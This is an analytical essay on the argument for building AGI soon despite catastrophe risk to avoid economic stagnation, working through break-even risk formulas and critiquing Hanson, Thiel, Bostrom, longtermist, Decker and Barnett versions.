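# AGI or stagnation: the argument for a single high-stakes bet on artificial general intelligence

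## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

The AGI-or-stagnation argument is a case for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, despite a large risk of disaster. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Supporters think that without it, growth in knowledge and living standards will end, and that the chance to build it will not last forever. If they are right, refusing to build AGI also does harm, and the remaining question is how high the risk of disaster must be before refusing becomes the better choice.

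Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Without AGI, growth in knowledge and living standards will stop, or nearly stop.
2. Humanity can build AGI only within a limited period, the window, which on the strictest versions lasts about a generation.
3. A world in which AGI goes well would be worth vastly more than a stagnant one.
4. So even a large risk of catastrophe is worth taking.

The conclusion in the fourth line does not quite follow from the three premises above it. The argument also needs a rule for choosing under risk, normally that one should pick the option with the highest expected value.

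Different writers defend different parts of this argument. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that innovation will nearly stop as world population falls, unless cheap human-level AI arrives first. His argument combines premises 1 and 2 and adds a deadline. Peter Thiel, the cofounder of PayPal and Palantir, regards AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, according to the summary of his views in *EA as Antichrist*. Schrager makes a milder claim in *AI May Be the US Economy's Only Hope*, which is that the United States needs a sudden jump in productivity because of its debts and ageing population, and that AI might supply one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to the argument's, but he reasons from the shortness of human lives rather than from stagnation,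 and he adds that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

Financial writers use "a bet on AI" differently, to mean the concentration of investment in a few companies. Investors could lose that bet without the world ending. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) collects finance experts' views on the danger of this concentration, and Atefi (2026), in *The illusion of diversification in an AI-obsessed market*, warns that a portfolio of hundreds of securities can amount to a single bet on AI.

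### The terms

AGI differs by degree from superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human in practically every field. An AGI could do the job of a competent chemist, while a superintelligence might do in a month what would take all the world's chemists decades. Bostrom does not draw an exact line between them, because his reasoning does not depend on one. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, is not convinced that AGI is a well-defined concept, and sees a continuum where others see a discrete point. His doubt matters here because the arithmetic below treats the launch of AGI as a single roll of the dice. Bostrom makes the same simplification and concedes that the real process may be a long series of small advances and deployments.

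Stagnation is a lasting end, or near end, to growth in knowledge and living standards. In a stagnant world, people in 2300 might earn what people earned in 2100, use the same machines and die of the same diseases at the same ages. Such a world need not be poor or unhappy. A planet that stayed at the living standards of present-day Denmark forever would count as stagnant. The starkest versions of the argument depend on stagnation being permanent, but Hanson expects innovation to restart some time after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries from now.

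Catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. In the second case, people might survive but no longer have any say in how the planet is run.

Launch risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe when AGI goes into use. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or disaster that continues as long as nobody builds it. Bostrom's summary of Binder's 2021 timing model uses the terms "transition" risk and "state" risk, respectively. Bostrom's example is a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill them during the operation, but without it, each day brings a small risk of a fatal cardiac event, and these risks accumulate. Over a century, a background risk of 0.2% a year comes to 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%, which is more than a launch risk of 10%.

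Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of $1,000 and a 90% chance of nothing has an expected value of $100, so someone who goes by expected value alone prefers it to a sure $90.

How we calculate "value" depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view includes only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also includes the good lives of people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose a policy took a year off every living person's life but allowed a billion additional people to live happily in the 23rd century. It would be bad on the person-affecting view but might be excellent on the impersonal one.

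This difference matters for premise 3. Most of the victims of a permanent stagnation would be people living in later centuries. Who they are and how many there will be depends on what people do now, so a case based on their losses relies on the impersonal view. Bostrom's case, by contrast, concerns the remaining years of people already alive and is person-affecting throughout. He prefaced the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a warning that it leaves out other important factors, which would have to be included to find the best timeline all things considered.

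### The break-even risk

Give catastrophe a value of 0, stagnation a value of S and success with AGI a value of W, where W is larger than S and S is larger than 0. Let p be the launch risk. Building AGI yields W with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)W. Not building yields S for certain. Building is the better option when

(1 − p)W > S

and dividing by W and rearranging gives

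p < 1 − S/W.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the two options have equal expected value. It depends only on the ratio of S to W, so the choice of units doesn't matter.

If success is worth twice as much as stagnation (S = 1, W = 2), the break-even risk is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. If success is worth ten times as much, the break-even risk is 90%. It is about 9% if success is worth only a tenth more than stagnation, and 99% if success is worth a hundred times as much. Bostrom's condition has the same form but uses quality-weighted years of remaining life for S and W. With 40 years for stagnation and 1,400 for success, his break-even risk is about 97%.

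The 50% result already fits poorly with how people choose. It implies that a coin flip between doubling everything and losing everything is exactly as good as not betting. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, and that they might refuse even if a small bonus were added.

Other ways of valuing the gains give far lower thresholds for acceptable risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a model of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, in which a planner acting for the good of society accepts an immediate, one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. In the formula above, that threshold corresponds to a W about 1.003 times as large as S. Bostrom's threshold is nearly 350 times higher. Both figures are limits on acceptable risk, not estimates of the actual risk, and they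 differ because the two models include different gains and weight them differently.

The value of stagnation moves the result just as strongly. Hold W at 10 and let S fall:

| Value of stagnation (S), with W = 10 | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 8 | 20% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 0 | 100% |

The lower the value S placed on stagnation, the more risk the same arithmetic permits, even without new evidence about AI. Two people can agree on how dangerous AGI is and how good success would be, yet the one who sets S at 5 will accept a risk of at most 50%, while the one who sets it at 0.1 will accept up to 99%. At S = 0, a stagnant world is no better than extinction, so any chance of success justifies a launch. Zero is a strange value to give a world with present-day living standards, which most people would surely prefer to no world.

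Background risk is a more defensible reason to set S low. Suppose a stagnant world has the 18% chance of destroying itself calculated above, and that this would wipe out all of S. The expected value of not building then drops from 1 to 0.82. The break-even risk rises from 50% to 59% if W = 2, but only from 90% to about 92% if W = 10, because S is already small relative to W.

Doubt about premise 1 has the opposite effect, weakening the argument even if the premise is probably true. Suppose there is a 30% chance that growth continues without AGI and leads to a world worth 8. Not building is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1, and the break-even risk at W = 10 falls from 90% to 69%.

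The zero for catastrophe is a choice too. If catastrophe has some other value C, lower than S, the condition becomes

p < (W − S)/(W − C).

With S = 1 and W = 10, the break-even risk falls from 90% to 45% if the catastrophe is much worse than nothing, such as a future of lasting misery at C = −10. It rises to about 95% if the catastrophe is milder, at C = 0.5. Bostrom makes this kind of upward adjustment when he notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would not necessarily kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

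### Waiting as a third branch

The argument so far has compared building AGI now only with never building it, but opponents of the bet often want to delay it instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), as its title implies, opposes building superintelligence too early. Bostrom observes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

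So add a third branch: wait, work on safety, and build later at a lower launch risk, q. Let r be the probability that the window is still open by then. If it has closed, the world gets S. Waiting is then worth

D = r(1 − q)W + (1 − r)S

and building now has to beat both S and D:

p < 1 − (the larger of S and D)/W.

Take S = 1 and W = 10 again, with a launch risk today of 50%. Building now is worth 5, which is five times as much as stagnation, and 50% is far below the two-branch limit of 90%. On that comparison the bet looks easy. But if a delay would cut the launch risk to 20%, and the window is certain to stay open, waiting is worth 8, and building now throws away three-eighths of what was on offer. How much risk the bet can carry depends on r:

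| Chance that the window stays open (r) | Value of waiting (D) | Break-even risk for building now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 90% |
| 25% | 2.75 | 72.5% |
| 50% | 4.50 | 55% |
| 70% | 5.90 | 41% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 20% |

At a launch risk of 50% the answer flips when r is 4/7, about 57%. Below that, build now; above it, wait.

These figures leave out the losses from delay. People die in the meantime, background risk continues and the benefits come later. If waiting reduced the value of success by a tenth, from 10 to 9, the flip would come at about 65%. How heavily to count such losses again depends on the moral view. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper for the point that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. Models of waiting build on the three-branch formula by putting numbers on these factors.

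The table also shows why the argument needs premise 2. Premises 1 and 3 can establish at most that building AGI is better than never building it, which is the worst alternative. A closing window sets r near zero, which rules out waiting. Without one, the argument must still show that the bet is better than waiting, the best alternative. Hanson's version does not rule out waiting entirely even if humanity misses his deadline, since a civilisation that starts innovating again centuries later could presumably try again.

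Waiting may also fail because developers are competing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the companies racing toward superintelligence as stuck in a collective action problem and holds that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. A single company may be able to choose only between building AGI and watching a rival build it. The formulas instead assume one chooser acting for humanity. Bostrom grants that his models share this fault, since they treat timing as something somebody could control, when nobody has that control.

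### The points of dispute

Almost every symbol in these inequalities is open to argument. S depends on whether growth would end without AGI, and for how long. r depends on whether there is a closing window and whether anyone could organise a delay. W depends on whose lives count and how quickly further gains lose value for people who already have a lot. The launch risk p is a forecast about a technology without precedent, and the background risk is not much easier to estimate.

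Better estimates would not end the disagreement, because some of it is about the method and about who may place the bet. Expected value is a natural guide for a gambler who can play many times, but it is much less obvious that it should decide a bet that might leave no one alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, substitutes their well-being for their actual preferences, and does not mention consent. Haggstrom thinks it reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, a condition that would apply whatever the break-even risk.

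## The case that growth stops unless AGI arrives in time

Hanson gives a demographic reason why growth, which has gone on for centuries, would stop, as Premise 1 requires. Because fertility is falling, he expects world population to peak in about thirty years. He holds that a falling population will eventually shrink the economy, and that the world finds new innovations at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy, so innovation would slow too.

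### Hanson's deadline

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson argues that people try the easiest and most profitable ideas first, so later innovations are harder to find, but a richer world with better tools is also better at finding them. Because growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, he infers that these two effects roughly cancel out, leaving a steady number of typical innovations each year. If the economy shrinks to 40% of its peak, that number falls to 40% or less of its previous level.

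One reader objected that this implies slower innovation, not a halt. Hanson's fuller explanation assumes that total innovation so far is proportional to total economic activity so far. In an economy that has always doubled every 24 years, the latest 24 years account for half of everything ever produced, so knowledge keeps growing by a steady percentage. In a shrinking economy, each decade adds a smaller share to the total, and that share tends towards zero. Hanson notes that a growth model by the economist Chad Jones gives the same result, with consumption per person levelling off. Firms would also lose economies of scale, and an older workforce would have more retired people to support, though each person would inherit more capital.

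In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* Hanson quantifies this by simplifying the future to steady growth with doubling time D, then a sudden switch to steady decline with halving time H. The declining economy produces only a finite total, even over an infinite future. He asks how long an economy that kept growing at the old rate would take to produce the same amount.

Set yearly output at the switch to 1. The declining economy's output over all later time adds up to H/ln 2. A growing economy produces (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) in its first T years. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

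T = D × log2(1 + H/D).

World output has doubled about every 24 years since 1980, and Hanson uses D = 23.9. With H = 60, T is 23.9 × log2(3.51), or 43.3 years. Adding the 30 years of ordinary growth before the switch gives 73.3 years' worth of innovation, as much as the world would have seen by about 2097 if growth had simply continued. He takes H from population, which depends on how many children women have:

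| Children per woman | Halving time (H) | Innovation after the switch | Total, with the first 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28.0 years' worth | 58.0 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43.3 years' worth | 73.3 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 61.9 years' worth | 91.9 |

The fertility figure in the last row appears to be a mistake. The other two rows imply that population holds steady at about 2.1 children per woman. On that basis, a fertility of 1.68 would halve the population in about 93 years, giving a total of about 85. A halving time of 120 years would require a fertility of about 1.77.

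These totals are years' worth of innovation at the old pace, not calendar years. In the middle row, about 28 of the 43 years' worth arrive in the first 60 calendar years after the switch, and the other 15 arrive over the centuries that follow. Hanson expects the true totals to be somewhat lower, because a real economy would slow down before it started to shrink.

Each year that the switch is delayed adds a year to the total, and forecasters disagree about when the switch will come. *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that population will probably peak in the 2080s and a *Lancet* study that puts the peak in 2064. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde suspects an even earlier peak. If the switch comes when population peaks, a peak in 2064 moves Hanson's 2097 to about 2107, and a peak in 2085 moves it to about 2128. The later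 date is slightly beyond Hanson's maximum of a century's worth of innovation.

AI matters in this argument as a replacement for workers. It has to be cheap enough to employ in enormous numbers before the decline goes far, but it does not have to be superintelligent. To meet that deadline, developers must invent it, work out the practical details, bring down costs and get past regulators. Hanson concludes that policies to slow AI make the deadline harder to meet.

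How much a delay would harm growth depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. A ten-year delay could be ruinous if AGI would have come five years before the deadline, but would do little harm if it would have come fifty years before. When Hanson made the calculation, he thought reaching human-level AI in time would be quite a challenge. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he calls it an "off chance" and describes his default future as several centuries of economic decline, starting in about forty years. In an older passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he puts a transition to far faster growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

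It is unclear whether Hanson has since changed his mind about when AGI will arrive. A reader commenting on his newer post, *This Time Is Always Different*, said he seemed to have dropped his earlier view that AGI was decades if not centuries away, but the post itself gives no date. If AGI is close, the demographic deadline is a weak objection to a short pause, because decades would remain before the deadline.

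In that post Hanson opposes a pause for a different reason, which is that pauses tend not to end. He knows of no committee that was given the power to hold back a big change until it seemed safe and then allowed it. He argues that such bodies have typically blocked change indefinitely, until outside forces undid the block. If the pause were worldwide, there would be no outside forces to undo it. He adds that most knowledge of AI comes from experience with it, so people would learn little while they waited. His argument relies on precedents that are mostly regional, but unlike the demographic deadline, it still gives a reason not to pause if AGI is near.

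Hanson also sees ways to avoid stagnation other than AGI. He thinks large enough payments to parents would raise fertility, and that governments could finance them with debt, though he doubts elites would accept the cultural changes involved. Much longer lives might help too. If all of this fails, he expects population to recover through insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, and innovation to resume only once the economy regains its former size.

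The most recent version of the argument, Smith's (2026) *Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came*, also raises the demographic worry. Smith recalls walking through Shimokitazawa, a Tokyo neighbourhood known for its youth culture, and finding it full of grey-haired people. The subtitle, "We had to roll the dice one more time", describes the bet in the past tense.

### Thiel's fifty-year slowdown

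Thiel thinks the slowdown started around 1970. In The Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he observes that in 1967 "technology" meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new medicines and the Green Revolution in farming as well as computers, while in 2026 it usually means computers. He points out that travel kept getting faster for centuries until Concorde, which went out of service in 2003, and that life expectancy is rising more slowly than it did earlier in the twentieth century. He also estimates that universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s. He reasons that even if science advances as fast as it did then, the average scientist achieves 99% less.

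That last figure is weaker evidence for stagnation than it seems. In Hanson's account of normal growth, ideas get harder to find while the resources for finding them increase. Output per researcher would then fall steadily even while the economy grew at its usual rate.

Thiel considers the possibility that the easy discoveries are gone, but he thinks culture matters more. He argues that people came to see science as a trap after the atomic bomb, and that research became cautious, bureaucratic and heavily regulated over the next decades. His main example is nuclear power, which he says regulators severely restricted because India had used transferred reactor technology to get the bomb in 1974. He says the reactor accidents that people usually blame were only the official reason.

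This diagnosis is hard to reconcile with premise 1. If fear and regulation caused the slowdown, a bolder society could build reactors and approve medicines without AGI. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, objects that Reagan and Thatcher already tried Thiel's remedy when they deregulated and cut taxes, and that by Thiel's account the stagnation continued. Thiel partly agrees. In The Spectator's *I've been allergic to AI for a long time* (2025), he says their policies were right for their time but could not work for all time.

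That leaves AI. In June 2025 Thiel told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that without AI there would be "just nothing going on". In the same interview, according to Commonweal, a Catholic magazine critical of him, he worried that a globalist left might block this last chance of escape in the name of safety. That December he told The Spectator, more conditionally, that if society has no other "vector of growth", "we would be out of our minds not to take it". *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique* gives a broader reason for the same view, comparing an AI pause to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most other technologies too.

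Yet Thiel told Douthat he was not sure AI could end the stagnation. He said it was roughly as big as the internet was in the late 1990s, a comparison he had also made in a conversation the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. He does not expect AI to solve the American budget deficit. He reasons that society already has plenty of clever people and has got stuck for other reasons, so a lack of intelligence may not be the problem.

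Someone with such modest hopes for AI should accept only a small risk to get it, about 9% if success is worth 10% more than stagnation. But in the second half of the Hoover Institution conversation, Thiel says of dangerous technologies that "it's even more dangerous not to do them". His reasoning depends on how bad he thinks stagnation would be.

### "Peace and safety"

Thiel expects stagnation to make politics nastier and more authoritarian, because people in an economy that has stopped growing can get ahead only by taking from one another. He told The Salient that budget deficits and student debt both depend on a lot of future growth, which is one reason he thinks stagnation cannot last. He also expects inheritance to matter more and cause resentment, since a stagnant economy creates less new wealth and much of what exists already has owners.

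Thiel gives no probabilities, but an example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose a stagnant world is worth 1 if it stays free and 0.2 if it turns totalitarian, and that the two are equally likely. S is then 0.6. If success with AI is worth 1.1 and removes the danger of tyranny, the break-even risk rises from 9% to 45%. But if AI is too weak to end the stagnation and only halves that danger, success is worth about 0.88 and the break-even risk falls to 31%. Thiel's doubts about AI therefore weaken the case for the bet, even if his fears about stagnation are entirely right.

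His greatest fear is a world government that freezes technology, which he calls the Antichrist. He says the Antichrist can be a person or a system, such as communism. The argument does not depend on the theology. People fear nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, and the obvious protection is an authority that can stop dangerous research anywhere on Earth. Such an authority would have to watch every keyboard to stop anyone from programming an AI, and nobody could move beyond its reach. It would win support with the slogan "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

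Thiel ranks this danger with nuclear war and AI weapons because he thinks it would be permanent. "Once you get a totalitarian one-world government, you can't reverse it," he told the Hoover Institution. The Catholic Herald (2026) explains his view that technological progress keeps power divided among several rivals, so if people stop inventing out of fear, they also lose their protection against a single ruler.

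Thiel has since tied this more directly to AI policy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things* that portrays the Antichrist as a kindly technocrat who appeals to existential risk to justify global regulation. According to Thiel, AI safety researchers unknowingly help such a ruler by building support for worldwide treaties and AI moratoriums. Lichtenberg notes that this view closely matches Thiel's business interests, and objects that it shuts down debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation's merits in good faith if its supporters serve the Antichrist.

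Thiel's business interests do not make him wrong, but he has not shown that a treaty on one technology would lead to a government over everything. States have restricted the spread of nuclear weapons by treaty since 1970 without creating a world government, although Thiel could answer that this also kept reactors from being built. Controls on AI might need more intrusive surveillance than controls on uranium, but anyone who claims this has to show it for a particular treaty.

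In the same Hoover Institution conversation, he also wonders whether a world that had kept up the pace of the 1960s would have destroyed itself by now, and concedes that going slowly may have been better than racing towards Armageddon. Supporters of the bet seldom mention this concession. He says he wants a narrow path that avoids both annihilation and world government, which is much more cautious than accepting any risk for the sake of growth.

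### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

Some philosophers think that permanent stagnation would be a disaster even if nobody in the stagnant world suffered. The idea goes back to Bostrom's 2002 article *Existential Risks*, which defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second part of the definition covers futures in which people survive. Bostrom listed a misguided world government that stops technological progress as one possible cause of such a future. Thiel treats Bostrom as an advocate of world government because of a later paper about controlling dangerous technologies, but Bostrom had already identified the outcome that Thiel fears.

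In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, a badly flawed form of technological maturity, and ruin after maturity. In a permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the control over nature and productive capacity that is feasible.

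A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, applied this to AI. It addressed longtermists, who hold that shaping the far future is a moral priority, and argued that without advanced AI, humans probably cannot settle other star systems, end scarcity or guard against every natural disaster. If humanity never built it, people might live on for 100,000 years at roughly today's level of welfare, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed everyone. That future could achieve as little as 0.0000001% of what was possible. Compared with a future that achieves half its potential, it would be almost as great a loss as extinction.

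If extinction is worth 0, stagnation 0.000000001 and success 0.5, the formula gives a break-even risk of 99.9999998%. The contributor did not recommend gambling at odds anywhere near that. He or she accepted that misaligned AI is a grave danger and called for guardrails alongside faster progress on beneficial AI. The practical claim was only that a pause has its own risks, because it makes permanent stagnation more likely.

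Even that claim needs something to make the stagnation permanent. A civilisation that survives for 100,000 years could change its mind about AI at any point in that time. The essay describes failure to build AI as locking in a poor future, but offers no mechanism that would keep later generations from trying.

### Which premises each version supplies

| | Growth ends without AGI | The window closes | Success is worth vastly more than stagnation |
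|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Yes, for centuries, unless births or lifespans rise in time | Yes, as population falls, though it may reopen | Not part of his calculation |
| Thiel | It has already slowed, and AI is the main exception | Only if a world government closes it | Doubtful, but stagnation could turn into tyranny |
| The longtermist version | Yes, on the ground that the hardest tasks need AI | Not shown | Yes, by a factor of hundreds of millions |

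None of them supplies all three. Other writers tie the window to limits on how long computing power can keep growing, but only Hanson, among those discussed here, puts a date on it. The stagnation he describes is temporary, so his deadline can't simply be combined with the longtermists' stakes to argue for a closing window and an almost unlimited tolerance for risk.

Suppose the pause lasts 1,000 years out of a possible 100,000, and that the civilisation that emerges knows how to build AGI safely. If each year of the future counts equally, the pause loses 1% of the total value. S is then 99% of W, and the break-even risk is 1%. A background extinction risk of 0.001% a year raises the break-even risk to only about 2%. At 0.2% a year, humanity would have less than a one-in-seven chance of surviving the pause, and the break-even risk would be about 87%. On the impersonal view, then, avoiding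 a pause like Hanson's justifies a large gamble only if humanity would probably not survive the pause.

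## The case from the lifespans of people now alive

Bostrom argues from the fact that nobody now alive would survive a pause of several centuries, even though humanity might. His case doesn't assume that growth will end, because almost everyone alive can already expect to die within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the title of their book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that 170,000 people currently die each day.

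Bostrom compares building AGI to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some opponents have, because he thinks humanity has no option as safe as declining to play. The patient's choice depends on how they feel about risk, how much they care about years far in the future, how much better they would feel if cured, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. Bostrom argues that each of these factors has a counterpart in the decision about AGI.

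The comparison to surgery makes the gamble look somewhat better than his own figures do. His patient has only months to live without the operation, whereas the average person has about 40 years left. A failed operation also kills only the patient, not their children and everyone else.

### The build-or-never model

Bostrom's simplest model compares only two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine can undo ageing, so that everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years (1/0.0007). Half of all people would die within about 970 years, mostly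 from external causes such as accidents.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy if p, the risk that it kills everyone at once, is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years cautious because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

His general formula allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without AGI and m1 the rate after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate. Stagnation is therefore worth q0/m0 and success q1/m1, and the break-even condition becomes

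p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

He also considers a much smaller gain, in which AGI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself turns out to be incurable. The break-even risks are then much lower:

| Quality of life after AGI | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
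| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Even the lowest of these figures is high. Someone with 40 good years ahead would probably refuse an operation that added 20 more but had a one-in-three chance of killing them. A patient who cared only about life expectancy would be indifferent, because the operation leaves it at 40 more years.

### Discounting, quality and caution

One of the three adjustments Bostrom adds is a discount rate, which makes later years count for less only because they are later. The death rates already account for the chance of dying before reaching them. With a discount rate d, a life with death rate m is worth 1/(m + d) instead of 1/m. At his medium rate of 3% a year, the 40 years count as 18.2 and the 1,400 years as 32.6. Success is then worth less than twice as much as going without AGI, and the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%.

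At a 3% discount rate, it hardly matters whether people would live for 1,400 years or forever. Endless life would be worth 33.3 discounted years, which raises the break-even risk only to 45%. The discount rate matters much more. The break-even risk is 61% at a rate of 1.5% and 32% at a rate of 5%.

Better quality of life, by contrast, makes the bet more favorable. If life after AGI is twice as good, success is worth 65.1 and the break-even risk rises to 72%. Because this benefit starts immediately, a doubling keeps the break-even risk above 50% however heavily people discount the future. Both the doubling and its start on launch day are assumptions.

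Extra years may also become less valuable the more of them a person has. Bostrom represents this by raising the number of discounted, quality-weighted years to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means more caution. Studies of how people value length of life typically find exponents between 0.65 and 0.85, and his medium case is 0.74, or γ = 0.26. Applying each adjustment in turn to the build-or-never choice gives these break-even risks:

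| Assumptions, each added to those above it | 40 years becomes 1,400 | 40 years becomes 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 33% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | 72% | 58% |
| Extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 61% | 47% |

Bostrom concludes that such adjustments do not overturn his basic result. The tolerable risk remains high in most rows, but someone who puts the launch risk at 50% would build AGI under some of these assumptions and refuse under others. In the right-hand column, the tolerance for risk comes mostly from assuming that life gets better, rather than from the extra years.

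The medium value of γ may also be too low. It implies that a person would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double the good years they have left. That is close to the coin flip that Bostrom himself expects few people to take. If γ were 1 or more, having no years left would be infinitely bad in this formula, and no risk of immediate death would be acceptable.

### Why the paper recommends no policy

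The working paper says it is clear that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. Bostrom calls this only plausible in the forum version, and that weaker claim fits the spread of results better.

Even if the argument from lifespans were certain, it would not show what a government should do, because trying to change the date of AGI has other effects. Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause could move the work to military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. An early pause that seemed pointless could also make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. But he thinks calls for a pause might do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research. His more elaborate models, in which the launch can be postponed, usually favour a delay of a few years at most, and the best date differs between old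 and young people and between rich and poor.

### Two less cautious versions

The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends developing AGI even at a substantial risk of human extinction. He describes extinction as "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". In his view, death is just the end of experience, so it harms people only while they are alive to fear it.

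This undermines his case. If dying early doesn't harm people, then living longer doesn't benefit them, and AGI loses much of its appeal. If extra years are valuable, extinction would deprive eight billion people of about 40 years each, and he has to weigh that loss against the chance of success, as in Bostrom's model.

Decker also believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since people risk their lives every day for lesser pleasures. That may be true of a small risk, but it is weak evidence that everyone would accept a risk of 50%. He thinks it is meaningless to ask what future people would choose, because even a slight delay in conception would produce a different person.

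He argues that people who think it simply wrong to endanger others do so themselves whenever they drive or pass on the flu, and concludes that the question has to be how much risk is acceptable. This is a good objection to an absolute rule against imposing risk, but it does not help much with AGI, where the possible risk is vastly greater than that of a drive to work.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) also puts present lives first, but his reason is that nobody can predict the distant future. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so he does not trust claims about the effects of AI policy over billions of years. He would rather rely on the benefits he expects for people now alive, such as faster medical progress and greater prosperity.

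Barnett also rejects the usual longtermist reply, from Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*. On that argument, extinction would prevent more than 10^23 future lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that wipes out all complex life. But an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build its own civilisation. He would still regard that as a disaster for the eight billion people killed, but not necessarily as the loss of all future value.

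This reply works only if the AI's civilisation would contain something valuable. Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that only biological minds can matter morally. Even if he is right, this particular civilisation might not be good, and even a small chance that it would be worthless makes the expected loss enormous again. His doubts about prediction are therefore the stronger part of his case.

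Barnett does not favour speed at any price. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. A simple count of lives supports both judgements. Ten percentage points of extinction risk amount to 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, against about 62 million deaths during a year's delay. One percentage point amounts to 80 million, against about 620 million deaths over a decade at the current rate. (Barnett's own figure for the decade is nearly a billion.)

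The count assumes that AGI would save everyone who would otherwise have died during the delay. The essay *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* similarly estimates that getting cures a year earlier could leave over 60 million more people alive, if AI becomes better than the best biomedical scientists at every step of research. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

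Barnett doubts that a delay would achieve even that. He thinks the risk is already very low, and that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared. But that method depends on someone being alive to learn from a failure, as engineers are after a plane crash, so it would not work if the first failure killed everyone.

### A certain death for 97%

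The sharpest objection in the forum discussion was based on a footnote in the working paper, where Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader applied this to a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people now and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so taking the deal is better under the build-or-never model.

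The reader expected nearly everyone to find this horrible, but argued that the original gamble is worse because a failed launch would leave nobody alive, while the roughly 240 million survivors of the mass killing could have children and rebuild. By this argument, anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the killing to the gamble and reject both.

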